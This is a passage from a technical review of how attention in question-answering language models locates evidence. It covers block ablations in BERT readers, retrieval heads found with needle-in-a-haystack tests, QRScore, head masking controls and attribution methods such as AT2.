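Cui and colleagues conclude that the passage-to-question and passage-to-passage blocks matter most. This holds in three of the four columns, but in the Chinese reader with normal training, removing the question-to-question block did slightly more damage than removing the passage-to-passage block. The SQuAD columns show why retraining is necessary. The trained reader lost 40 points without the question-to-question block, but a reader retrained without it lost only 4, so most of the initial damage came from unfamiliar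 states rather than missing information.

Cui and colleagues attribute the importance of the passage-to-question block to length. A passage has far more tokens than a question, so disabling this block cuts off many more tokens from the other text. A simpler explanation is that the output layer picks the answer from the passage states. If no passage token can attend to the question, those states contain nothing about it, except what might leak through the special tokens, and the reader must give nearly the same answer to every question on a paragraph. SQuAD has about five questions per paragraph, so a score of 12.8% is roughly what one would expect.

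The question-to-passage block hardly matters for the same reason. It adds information to the question's states, which the output layer ignores. This is the block closest to the popular picture of attention, in which the model uses the question's words to search the passage for the answer. Ablations of BiDAF had shown a similar order, with the weights over the question contributing more than those over the passage.

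The 34.4% without passage-to-passage attention is surprisingly high, but passage tokens can still share information indirectly, because question tokens can gather it from the passage and passage tokens can then get it from the question. Disabling a direct link therefore measures only what that link adds to the indirect routes. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) gives the same warning about models that read images and text. On CMRC, the reader that adapted to the missing block did worse than the one that didn't, and the paper doesn't explain why.

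### Do the largest weights matter most?

Cui and colleagues also removed only the ten highest weights in a block. In the passage-to-question block, this lowered the SQuAD score to 45.8%. In the passage-to-passage block, it lowered the score only to 78.4%, although removing the whole block left 6.9%. That block's contribution is therefore spread over many weights, and its brightest cells say little about it. (Ten weights are also a much smaller share of the larger block.)

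In another test, Cui and colleagues removed one weight at a time, from the highest to the tenth highest, and correlated the score with the rank of the removed weight. A positive correlation means that larger weights matter more. It was 0.77 on SQuAD and 0.78 on CMRC for the passage-to-question block, but only 0.16 and 0.13 for the question-to-passage block. With only ten ranks, the passage-to-passage values of 0.53 and 0.29 cannot be reliably distinguished from zero. They conclude that attention is a "conditional explanation" that depends on the block.

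This conclusion does little to help someone find the answer on an attention map. Weight clearly tracks importance in only one block, and that block's weights are spread over the question. A map of them would shade words such as "Where" but could not mark the answer, "Paris".

One of their examples is the question "Where is the pen?" about a passage that mentions a green pen "on the chair" and a red book "on the desk". In last-layer heads they picked by hand, "Where" attends to both "on the desk" and "on the chair". The weights locate both places but do not show which one answers the question.

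Large weights on special tokens also mattered little. The reader still scored 79.0% on SQuAD without attention to any of the three tokens, and removing them one at a time barely changed the score. This fits the earlier evidence that separators act as attention sinks.

When Cui and colleagues disabled a block in only one layer, passage-to-passage attention mattered from the first layer on, but removing the last layer's attention caused no noticeable loss in performance. This is another reason for caution about studies that examine only the last layer, such as the comparison of XLNet with human gaze. The two passage blocks also mattered most in ELECTRA and ALBERT, two other pretrained Transformers, although in ALBERT the passage-to-question block mattered only about as much as the two question blocks. Disabling a block in any single layer had little effect on the large versions of all three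 models, perhaps because other layers could supply the same information.

They also report that "why" questions depend more on every block, especially the question-to-question and passage-to-passage blocks. They suggest that harder questions need a deeper understanding of the text. There were only 158 "why" questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 4 points.

### Following the answer through the layers

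Attention singles out the answer in some layers of these readers. In *Block-Skim*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2021) compared the weights on answer tokens and irrelevant tokens in a BERT-base reader trained on SQuAD. The weights looked the same in layer 4, but those on answer tokens were clearly larger in layer 9. They then trained a small classifier to predict from the attention maps which 32-token stretches contained the answer, and dropped the others from later layers. F1 stayed at 88.5 with a third of the computation. This is good evidence that attention locates the answer, though training the classifier and the reader together pushed the weights towards marking it.

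van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, examined the states instead of the weights, partly because of Jain and Wallace's results. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on each layer's states to predict whether a sentence contained facts needed for the answer. On SQuAD and bAbI, the probe did best in the higher layers. They also plotted the states in two dimensions and described four phases:

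- tokens group by topic
- names group with their attributes
- the question's tokens move close to the relevant sentence
- the answer separates from everything else

For "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", the answer "detention" is separated from the other tokens in the last layer. In one case where the reader wrongly answered "lectures", the question's tokens had moved close to those of the wrong sentence.

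The phases come from plots of selected examples, so they are suggestive at best. The probe is stronger evidence, but it shows only that a layer contains the information, not that the reader uses it. Both the probe and the reader did poorly on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several places.

Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, came closer to measuring what the model uses. For SQuAD and for DuoRC, a dataset of questions about film plots, they applied integrated gradients to the states entering each layer and picked the five passage words that mattered most to the answer. The table gives the percentage of those words in each category.

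| Layer | Dataset | Answer words | Words shared with the question | Words within five of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | SQuAD | 27.0 | 22.9 | 9.5 |
| Sixth | SQuAD | 30.8 | 14.7 | 11.6 |
| Last | SQuAD | 34.6 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| First | DuoRC | 35.1 | 17.9 | 27.5 |
| Sixth | DuoRC | 36.3 | 16.2 | 28.0 |
| Last | DuoRC | 44.4 | 6.0 | 33.7 |

Ramnath and colleagues infer that early layers connect the question with the passage and later layers refine the answer. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019), a seminar report that used DeepLIFT, describes the same shift from the question's keywords to the answer. But the shift is gradual, and answer words already form the largest of the three groups in the first layer.

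On SQuAD questions that ask for a number, the top five words included 5.6% of the passage's numbers in the first layer and 17.7% in the second-to-last, yet the reader got 87.35% of these questions exactly right. They took this to mean that BERT focuses on confusing words, but the softmax at the output may provide a simpler explanation. Suppose "eight" has a probability of 0.9 and "four" has 0.1. A small increase in the score of "eight" raises its probability at a rate of 0.09 per unit, and a small increase in the score of "four" lowers the probability of "eight" at the same rate. Their measure ignores direction, so near the output it will give high importance to a close alternative even when the reader correctly ranks it below the answer.

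The claim about early layers also needs qualifying. In *DeFormer*, Cao, Trivedi and colleagues (2020) removed all attention between question and passage from the lower nine of BERT-base's 12 layers and retrained the model, partly by having it imitate the original. F1 on SQuAD fell only from 88.5 to 87.1, and accuracy on RACE from 66.3% to 64.5%. They also found that in an ordinary BERT reader, the passage states in the lower layers changed little when the question changed. So the words that a passage shares with the question may matter early on, but a retrained BERT does nearly as well when only its top three layers compare the two texts.

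### What held up in larger models

Most later large language models generate text from left to right, so no token can attend to a later one. If the passage comes before the question, passage tokens cannot attend to question tokens. BERT readers could answer almost no questions without that attention, but these models answer questions well.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 such models on RACE and other multiple-choice datasets. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came first. Disabling attention from the answer options to the passage lowered this to 42.5%. When the passage came last, the options couldn't attend to it, and the average was 54.5%, close to the score without any passage. The order made almost no difference for BERT-type models.

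Cui and colleagues' ranking of the blocks therefore applies specifically to models that predict the answer from the passage states. Left-to-right models produce the answer at the end of the prompt, so later tokens have to receive information from the passage. In both designs, the important attention brings information from the other text to the positions where the model produces its answer.

The finding that the answer emerges late has held up better. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied 18 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They took the middle-layer state at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another prompt with a different story and question. The model then answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, that answer kept at least 70% of its normal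 probability. So the middle layers at the last token had processed the question, and later layers fetched the answer.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, found a similar result in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They let only a window of 8 to 12 consecutive layers attend to a name in a short prompt. No window in the first half of the layers enabled the model to return the name, but some in the second half nearly restored normal performance.

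They also cut the other words' attention to the name but let the last token attend to it. They did this after the softmax, which left the remaining weights unchanged. Cui and colleagues' method does not ensure this. Almost half of the answers then referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". Attention among the words of a text therefore still matters in a newer model, even when the last token can attend directly to the answer.

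Cui and colleagues found no consistent pattern by head across their English and Chinese readers. But Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) later studied several larger models in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, and traced answers taken from the passage largely to about ten heads in each model.

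## Heads in large language models that find the evidence

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 attention heads. Most of these 1,024 heads play little part in finding an answer. Many attend mostly to the first token or to neighbouring words, so an attention map averaged over all the heads could look uninformative even if a few attended mostly to the evidence. Since 2024, researchers have searched for those few heads and then disabled them to see whether the model can still answer.

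### A fact hidden in irrelevant text

To search for these heads, researchers need texts in which they know where the evidence is. They usually use the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Kamradt introduced in 2023. A tester hides one short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to examine models from four families. One needle was a statement that nothing in San Francisco beats having a sandwich in Dolores Park. They ran about 600 tests on each model, combining three needles with haystacks of 20 lengths, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and inserting the needle at ten depths. They also checked that the model could not answer from memory.

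This design avoids two weaknesses of the planted answers in RACE. The needle's position varies, so a head cannot score well just by attending to the end of the text. The models also pass most of the tests, whereas the RACE readers got most of their questions wrong. But a sentence about sandwiches stands out in a text about something else, so a head might attend to it because it is out of place rather than because it matches the question.

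### Heads that copy

Wu and colleagues define a retrieval head as one that often copies from the needle. A head copies a token if two things are true at the moment the model writes it: the token occurs in the needle, and the head's highest weight is on that same token there. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies:

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copies / tokens in the needle

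Suppose the needle is "Mary met John in Paris" and the model repeats it in full. If the head's highest weight is on the right word for "Mary", "John" and "Paris" but not for "met" or "in", its score is 3/5 = 0.6.

With a threshold of 0.1, only about 3% to 6% of the heads in each model qualified as retrieval heads, and roughly half or more never copied anything. Fine-tuning a model hardly changed which heads qualified. Wu and colleagues then disabled, or masked, the 50 highest-scoring heads and ran new needle tests. Every model's score fell below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. With its retrieval heads masked, a model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich and the park mentioned in the needle. With only some of them masked, its answer included the sandwich but left out the park. On questions about recent news articles, masking lowered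 one model's F1 score by up to 23.1%.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses this definition, which leaves out a good deal. It counts only the position with the highest weight, so a head that puts 0.9 on the start marker (an attention sink) and 0.08 on "Paris" gets no credit, although 0.08 is far more than a word in a long text would get if attention were uniform. The definition also excludes paraphrases. If the needle contains "Orwell" and the model answers "George", no head counts as having copied the answer.

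### Attention from the question to the evidence

A second definition looks at the heads while the model reads the question, before it has written anything. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, call the measure QRScore:

QRScore(h) = (1/|q|) × the sum of Aₕ(t → d) over all question tokens t and evidence tokens d

|q| is the number of question tokens, and Aₕ(t → d) is the weight that head h gives to token d when it attends from token t. QRScore is the total attention a head gives to the evidence, averaged over the question's tokens. Computing it requires marked evidence but not an answer, so it works on ordinary questions as well as on needle-in-a-haystack tests.

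Take a text of 1,000 words that contains "Mary met John in Paris", followed by the question "Where did Mary meet John?". These are invented weights for one head, with each word treated as one token:

| Question word | Mary | met | John | in | Paris | Mass on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| did | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
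| Mary | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| meet | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| John | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The last column adds up to 1.00, and dividing by five question words gives a QRScore of 0.20. The uniform share of the sentence is 5/1,000 = 0.005, so the head gives the evidence 40 times as much attention as an even spread would. The comparison matters because longer evidence gets a higher score even when attention is spread evenly. With a 200-word paragraph as the evidence in the same text, an even spread would give a QRScore of 0.20.

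The answer itself, "Paris", gets little of this attention, averaging 0.022, or about a ninth of the sentence's total. A high QRScore therefore shows that a head finds the evidence, but not that it singles out the answer.

The two definitions select partly different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 32 heads by QRScore and the top 32 by copying have only eight in common, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a substantial divergence. But two random sets of 32 would share one head on average, so the two kinds of head are clearly related.

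Masking the top 32 heads by QRScore made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage. This is surprising because Zhang and colleagues had chosen the copying heads using the needle test itself, and the QRScore heads using questions about long chat histories. Perhaps a model has to find the evidence while it reads the question, and several heads can do the copying afterwards.

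QRScore can also rank passages by how much attention they get from the question. In the same chat histories, 16 heads selected by QRScore put 85.6% of the relevant passages near the top of the ranking. Copying heads managed 81.5%, all heads together 73.2% and 16 random heads 59.8%. Even random heads did about as well as the keyword method BM25, at 57.5%, so a good ranking does not by itself show that the selected heads are special. (BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and counts rare words more.)

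*Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such heads with a model of the same size trained to rank passages. Without further training, the heads placed more of the relevant passages in their top five on all four datasets, averaging 58.1% against the trained model's 54.8%. *DySCO* (2026), a method that rescales attention during generation, also builds on heads with high QRScores.

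### Subtracting the score for an uninformative question

A head may attend to the evidence whatever the question is, for example because the evidence stands near the end or looks out of place. The uniform share doesn't correct for this. Several studies therefore run the model again on the same text with an uninformative question, usually just "N/A", and subtract the result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, write the calibrated score as

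s = (1/N) × the sum of (uᵢ − uᵢ⁰) over N examples,

where uᵢ is the head's QRScore on example i and uᵢ⁰ is its score on the same evidence with the uninformative question.

Suppose the head above still puts 0.15 on Mary's sentence when the question is "N/A". Its calibrated score is then only 0.05. Another head with a QRScore of 0.12, but 0.01 for "N/A", gets 0.11 and moves ahead of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* that the score can be negative. This happens when the evidence gets more attention with "N/A" than with the real question. They also found that the wording of the uninformative question barely affected the ranking of heads.

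Calibration removes only the attention a head would give the text without a question. A head that attends to any sentence containing a number whenever the question asks for one would still score well. Ruling this out requires testing the head with another real question about the same text.

### Sixteen heads and a keyword search

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) test such heads in *HeadMem*, a memory for documents that people will ask about later. The model reads the document once, in chunks of 4,096 tokens, and stores only the keys of a few heads. When a question arrives, the model reads it without the document, and each selected head uses its stored keys to compute the question's attention weights over the whole document. The model then rereads about 2,000 tokens, mostly from around the places with the highest total weight, and answers. The test is demanding because the model reads the document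 and the question separately until it selects what to reread, so the heads cannot rely on passage states that already contain information about the question.

To select the heads, Ma and colleagues used 80 questions on texts of 16,000 tokens. They scored each head with a version of QRScore that measures the attention mass on the answer's tokens, and kept the top 16. They then used other questions, on texts of 128,000 tokens, to check how often the selected 2,048 tokens contained the answer.

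| Method of selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 selected heads | 80.9% | 74.3% |
| BM25 | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| Random scores | 1.3% | 8.0% |

On Qwen2.5, calibration with "N/A" raised the result from 74.3% to 78.6%, though Ma and colleagues left it out of their final method. The choice of heads matters a lot. On Llama, adding up the weights of all the heads in four layers found only 28.4% of the answers, while the single best head, in the third layer, found 79.9%.

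The averages cover five kinds of task, and each text contains the answers to eight questions. Ma and colleagues could therefore check whether the text selected for one question also contained the answers to the others, which is the control that "N/A" cannot provide. These are the Llama results at 128,000 tokens:

| Task | Heads: own answer | Heads: another question's answer | BM25: own answer | BM25: another question's answer |
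|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted facts, one value each | 100% | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| Planted facts, several values each | 97% | 34% | 95% | 34% |
| Chains of variables | 51% | 35% | 20% | 1% |
| SQuAD questions | 88% | 16% | 81% | 14% |
| HotpotQA questions | 69% | 3% | 56% | 4% |

In the first row, the heads find every answer, but they select all eight planted facts whichever one the question is about, because the facts all have the same form. More than half of the heads' overall advantage over BM25 comes from the chains of variables, where much of their success isn't specific to the question either. On SQuAD and HotpotQA, the selection clearly depends on the question, but the advantage there is three questions out of 32.

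A larger test set gives a better comparison on these two datasets. At 32,000 tokens, the text selected by the heads contained the answer to 146 of 160 questions, compared with 133 for BM25. At 128,000 tokens, the figures were 132 and 133. So the heads locate answers in ordinary paragraphs, but in very long texts they perform about as well as a good keyword search.

### What the model loses without them

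These results concern whether the heads locate the evidence. To test whether the models use these heads, Ma and colleagues gave the models the full 32,000-token text again and masked the selected heads by setting their output to zero. For comparison, they masked 23 random sets of 16 heads. Each random set had the same number of heads per layer as the selected set, because heads in some layers are more important to the model in general.

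| Masked heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 71.5 |
| The 16 selected heads | 54.4 | 44.1 |
| 16 random heads of the same layers, median | 79.3 | 64.2 |
| Range of the 23 random sets | 52.6 to 85.5 | 52.8 to 71.2 |

Both models depend on their selected heads. On Qwen2.5, masking them did more damage than masking any of the random sets. On Llama, however, masking three of the random sets was at least as harmful. The five most harmful random sets all contained one of two particular heads. Masking one of these heads alone lowered the score by about 17 points, and masking the other lowered it by about 10. Neither is among the 16 selected heads, so a model can depend heavily on a head that does not stand out for its attention to the answer. It is unclear what these two heads do, but they may prepare information that the selected heads need.

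The wide range also shows why one random set is a poor control. A researcher who drew only the worst set would have concluded that the selected heads mattered no more than random ones. Comparing against random sets is even more necessary when more heads are masked. Masking Llama's top 64 heads left a score of 7.1, but masking random sets of 64 also lowered the median score to 48.2.

Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it does, including any work unrelated to the evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues used a narrower intervention in a model that processes text and images. In the selected heads, they blocked only the attention paths between the evidence and the tokens of the question and answer. Performance still fell substantially. This is stronger support than zeroing gives for the idea that the heads matter because they pass on information from the evidence.

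Li, Wang and colleagues also found that masking heads throughout did much more damage than masking them only while the model wrote its answer. Some of the retrieval must therefore happen while the model reads the text and the question. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that their QRScore heads mattered more than the copying heads.

### Matching words

Part of what the selected heads do is simple induction. An induction head, a type researchers described in 2022, continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mary met" and later "Mary" again, the head attends from the second "Mary" to "met", the word that followed the first.

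Ma and colleagues tested for induction with sequences of 200 random tokens shown twice, where only the repetition can guide attention. From each token in the second copy, Llama's selected heads put an average weight of 0.195 on the token that had followed it in the first copy, compared with 0.023 for the other heads. Across all of Llama's heads, this induction score had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the score used to select the heads.

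The same pattern appeared on real questions. When a question word also occurred in the text, the selected heads put 9.0% of that word's attention on the positions right after its occurrences, compared with 0.4% for the other heads and 0.05% by chance. The pattern was weaker in Mistral's heads. Qwen2.5's heads instead attended to the matching words themselves, at 7.0%, compared with 0.3% for the other heads.

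The invented weights for "Mary met John in Paris" follow Llama's pattern, and the highest run from "Mary" to "met" and from "John" to "in". They are high in the right sentence because the question repeats its names. BiDAF's similarity matrix was meant to find the right part of the passage in much the same way. Word matching also explains why one head in the third layer does almost as well as all 16, since recognising a repeated name takes little processing.

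In the variable task, a text might contain the statements "A = 73", "B = A" and "C = B" far apart, and the question asks which variables have the value 73. Matching the question's words finds only the first statement, because the others don't contain "73". This explains why HeadMem's selection never included all five statements of a chain in the test set.

Ma and colleagues then added the missing statements to the selection by hand. At 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama's score from 35.8 to 98.8 and Qwen2.5's from 23.0 to 92.2, compared with only 60.8 and 39.5 when the models read the full text. Both models could combine the statements easily once they had them. On HotpotQA, which requires two paragraphs, supplying both raised Llama's score from 48.8 to 63.8 and Qwen2.5's from 37.5 to 60.0.

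HeadMem misses links partly because it reads the question separately from the text. When Llama read both together, 16 heads chosen by their attention from the last token of the prompt found 82.5% of the variables at 128,000 tokens, compared with 51.2% for HeadMem's heads. In ordinary reading, the state at "B = A" can already contain the information that A is 73, and a later layer can use it. HeadMem's failure on chains therefore overstates the limits of attention heads in normal use.

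### Evidence that shares no words with the question

If the heads only matched words, they should fail when the question and the evidence share no words. NoLiMa is a needle test made of such pairs. For instance, the needle might be a sentence about Mary living beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be who has been to France. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the 2,048 tokens selected for Llama contained the needle. The second column gives those tokens as a share of the text, which is roughly how often a random selection would contain the needle.

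| Length of the text | Share selected | BM25 | Top two heads | All 16 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 25% | 16.2% | 36.6% | 73.1% |
| 32,000 tokens | 6% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 35.5% |
| 128,000 tokens | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 7.9% |

BM25 does worse than random selection, presumably because it ranks passages that repeat the question's words higher. The 16 heads do three to six times better than chance. At 8,000 tokens, Llama scored 34.8 with the text the heads selected, about the same as with the full text (31.7) and far above its score with BM25's selection (9.0).

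In Ma and colleagues' NoLiMa results, the heads often find needles that have no token in common with the question when the text is shorter, but miss more than nine in ten at 128,000 tokens. The paper's statement that the heads "miss evidence that shares no token with the question" is therefore too strong.

The difference between two heads and 16 offers a possible explanation. The top two are both in the third layer, where states still mostly represent single words, and in the longest texts they do no better than chance. The others are spread over layers up to the 28th. In the later layers, the state at "Eiffel Tower" may well contain something about France, so comparing queries with keys would amount to comparing meanings. But the results cover only the top two heads and all 16 together, so they don't show which of the other 14 find the needles, or how.

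### Heads that change during an answer

Wu and colleagues had already found that the heads that copy from the needle vary somewhat from test to test, which a fixed list of 16 heads doesn't show. In one Llama 2 model, 12 heads copied something from the needle in every test, while weaker heads copied only certain phrases.

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying definition to one generated token at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads copied at each step, but 238 copied at least once. The overlap between consecutive steps (the number of heads active at both divided by the number active at either) was 0.28, or about six shared heads if 13 are active at each step.

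To test whether the momentary heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran each step twice. They identified the heads that were copying in the first run, then masked those heads and generated the token again. The model then failed the needle test at nearly every length and depth. Masking the same number of heads from the usual fixed list, or at random, did much less damage. When they masked only some of the momentary heads, other heads from the fixed list became active, but not enough for the model to answer correctly.

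The heads vary, but the comparison is biased towards the momentary set. Lin and colleagues chose that set after seeing which token each head was about to help write, whereas they chose the fixed list from average behaviour on many samples. A head that was copying a moment ago is a better target than one that usually copies but may not be copying this time. A fairer control would mask heads whose highest weight at that step is on a different word of the needle.

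The task can also change what the heads do. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records scattered through a long text. When Qwen3-8B answered immediately, its retrieval heads spread their attention over most of the records at the same time. When it reasoned in writing first, some heads attended to the records one after another. In one example, about 90% of the attention that a head gave to records went to the next one on the list.

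After writing out this reasoning, the model no longer needed the original records. When Shan and colleagues erased its internal states for the records just before the final count, accuracy stayed at 97%, but erasing the states for the written reasoning lowered accuracy to 1%. An attention map of the final answer alone would therefore not show the steps at which the model used the evidence.

Text length has a smaller effect. Li, Wang and colleagues found that 60% to 76% of the top heads, depending on the task, stayed the same when texts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Heads selected on the short texts were still essential on the long ones, where masking them reduced accuracy to 9.1% for text needles and 0% for image needles.

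### Selecting heads by chance

With a thousand heads to choose from, some will score well by luck. If no head in Llama attended preferentially to the evidence, and their average scores on a small sample differed only through random noise, the best 16 of 1,024 would still score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. These heads would appear specialized on the sample used to choose them but would score no better than the others, on average, on new questions.

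So researchers have to select heads on one set of examples and test them on another, as most of the studies above do. In HeadMem, the rank correlation between heads' scores in the selection sample and their attention to answers in new texts was 0.98 for Llama, 0.80 for Mistral and 0.75 for Qwen2.5. Correlations this high would be very unlikely if the differences between heads were noise. When Zhang and colleagues selected the top 64 heads on three separate samples of 128 questions, any two lists had at least 50 heads in common.

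The effects of masking also hold on new examples. Wang and colleagues hid a spoken six-digit number in long videos and asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that also processes sound, to report it. The model was right on 98.3% of examples that had not been used to select the heads. Masking the top 5% of heads lowered this to zero, while masking random heads from the same layers left it at 96.9%. Shan and colleagues tested the heads they had selected on newly generated texts. Masking these heads changed Qwen3-8B's direct counts by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for random heads.

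The choice of method raises a subtler form of the problem. Ma and colleagues chose to use 16 heads after seeing Llama's results on the same development questions that gave the 80.9%, so that figure could be slightly too high. On test questions that played no part in the choice, a version with compressed keys found 82.5% of the answers and BM25 found 74.9%. The heads did just as well as before, but their lead over BM25 shrank from 11.6 points to 7.6.

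Testing heads on new questions of the same kind cannot show whether they work only for that kind. Ma and colleagues repeated the selection without the SQuAD and HotpotQA questions, using only planted facts and chains of variables. The new list shared 11 of its 16 heads with the old one but lacked both of the important heads in the third layer. With the new list, Llama's score at 128,000 tokens fell from 72.4 to 19.0. On another collection of questions about documents, the score fell by only 2.2 points. Two lists that share most of their heads can therefore perform very differently on one set of tasks and almost equally well on another.

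Some heads matter well beyond the task used to find them. Li, Wang and colleagues used needle tests to select heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, then masked those heads while the model answered questions about long documents. The score fell from 48.2% to 5.7%. Masking the same number of random heads lowered it to 32.2%, so more than a third of the drop could have come from disabling that many heads of any kind.

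## Using attention to name the source of an answer

If a few heads attend to the evidence, their weights might serve as citations. A user could ask about a long contract and see the answer next to the clause it came from. Attribution here means identifying the part of the input that caused an answer. Finding text that supports the answer is a different task, because text can support an answer without having caused it, as the fish-oil example showed. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) call that task corroborative attribution, a term from Worledge and colleagues, and study influence instead.

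### Measuring influence by removal

The usual standard for measuring a source's influence is ablation, which here means removing a whole source, such as a sentence, and seeing how the model's output changes. This directly tests whether the model uses the source, and it requires no assumptions about attention heads, hidden states or attention sinks. But removing each sentence in turn takes 77 extra runs for a document of 77 sentences.

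ContextCite, a 2024 method, instead removes a random half of the sources many times and fits a linear formula to the results:

predicted score of the answer = b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i was kept and 0 if it was removed, and the fitted weight wᵢ is the source's attribution score. The fitting procedure favours solutions in which most weights are zero, so it can work with fewer ablations than sources. However, *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite with 64 ablations to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, and with fewer measurements than unknowns, the fit gave non-zero weights to only a few sentences. The ablations also have to be repeated for every new answer.

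### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted to pay for the ablations only once. Their method, AT2, learns to predict the effects of ablation from attention weights:

1. The model answers 2,000 training prompts. Each sentence of an answer is a separate target.
2. For each prompt, the researchers hide about half of the context's tokens at random from all heads, and do this 32 times. Each time they record the probability p of the original sentence, converted to log(p / (1 − p)).
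3. Each source s gets the score θ₁a₁(s) + … + θₕaₕ(s). Here aₖ(s) is the attention mass that head k puts on the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer sentence, and θₖ is the head's coefficient.
4. Training adjusts the coefficients until the total score of the visible tokens correlates as closely as possible with the recorded values.
5. For a new answer, the coefficients stay fixed, and the scores come from the attention weights alone.

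In Llama-3.1-8B, this means one coefficient for each of the 1,024 heads. Suppose one head puts 0.20 of its attention on the sentence with the answer and 0.02 on the opening sentence, while another puts 0.05 on the answer sentence and 0.60 on the opening. A plain average gives the answer sentence 0.125 and the opening 0.31. If the first head has a coefficient of 1 and the second 0.05, the weighted sums are about 0.20 for the answer sentence and 0.05 for the opening, so the answer sentence ranks first.

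Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, enough to attribute 2,000 answers directly with 32 ablations each. After that, attributing an answer takes less than half as long as a single run.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random ablations. AT2 consistently beat gradients and a plain average of attention over all heads on both measures, and did about as well as a method fitted separately to each answer using a substantial number of ablations. The plain average was especially poor on Phi-3.5-mini. When that model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 attended to the three distances the answer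 mentioned, but the average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when learned from general instructions as when learned from the task itself.

AT2's success is evidence about which text the model uses, as well as where the answer is, because the scores predict the effect of removing text. It lends little support to ordinary attention maps, though, because AT2 needed the ablations to determine which heads to trust. The coefficients are also the same for every answer, so they cannot show when a head that usually matters was outweighed on a particular question.

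AT2 also improved answers on HotpotQA, where each question comes with several passages, of which only two are relevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored the passages with AT2, kept the highest-scoring ones and had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, this raised the F1 score more than pruning with plain averages or with 32 ablations per question. The gain is mainly evidence that AT2 locates relevant passages, because a faithful attribution would keep an irrelevant passage that had caused a wrong first answer, and the second answer might well be wrong too.

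### Finding one head by patching

Basu and colleagues selected heads by intervening on them instead of fitting coefficients. They first needed to know whether an answer came from the context or from the model's memory, meaning what its parameters had stored in training. They took 1,000 factual questions, such as where the mountain Vinson Massif is, and had a language model write a paragraph about each. In one version of the paragraph, they replaced the true answer, Antarctica, with "Africa", so a model that answers "Africa" must have taken it from the paragraph. In the other, they replaced the true answer with a dash, so a model that answers "Antarctica" must rely on memory.

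Then they used patching, which replaces part of one run with the same part of another. They ran the model on the normal prompt and on a corrupted prompt with unrelated words in place of the mountain and the answer. They copied one head's output at the last token from the corrupted run into the normal run and held every other component at its normal value, so that only the head's direct effect on the output could change. Each head's score was 1 minus the remaining probability of the original answer. They then patched the top-scoring heads together, adding more until that probability was close to zero.

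About 10 heads were enough for an average score above 0.95 when the answer came from the context. Answers from memory needed more than 30 heads to reach a fairly high score, and depended more on the layers' feed-forward networks. Disabling the direct connections of the context components lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on another dataset, NQ-Swap, from 84% to 12%.

Basu and colleagues describe the overlap between the two sets of components as low, but for Llama-3-8B, six of the 14 context heads they list are also among the 83 memory heads. About one would be expected by chance. The two routes clearly share some components, though the head with the largest effect on context answers isn't among the memory heads.

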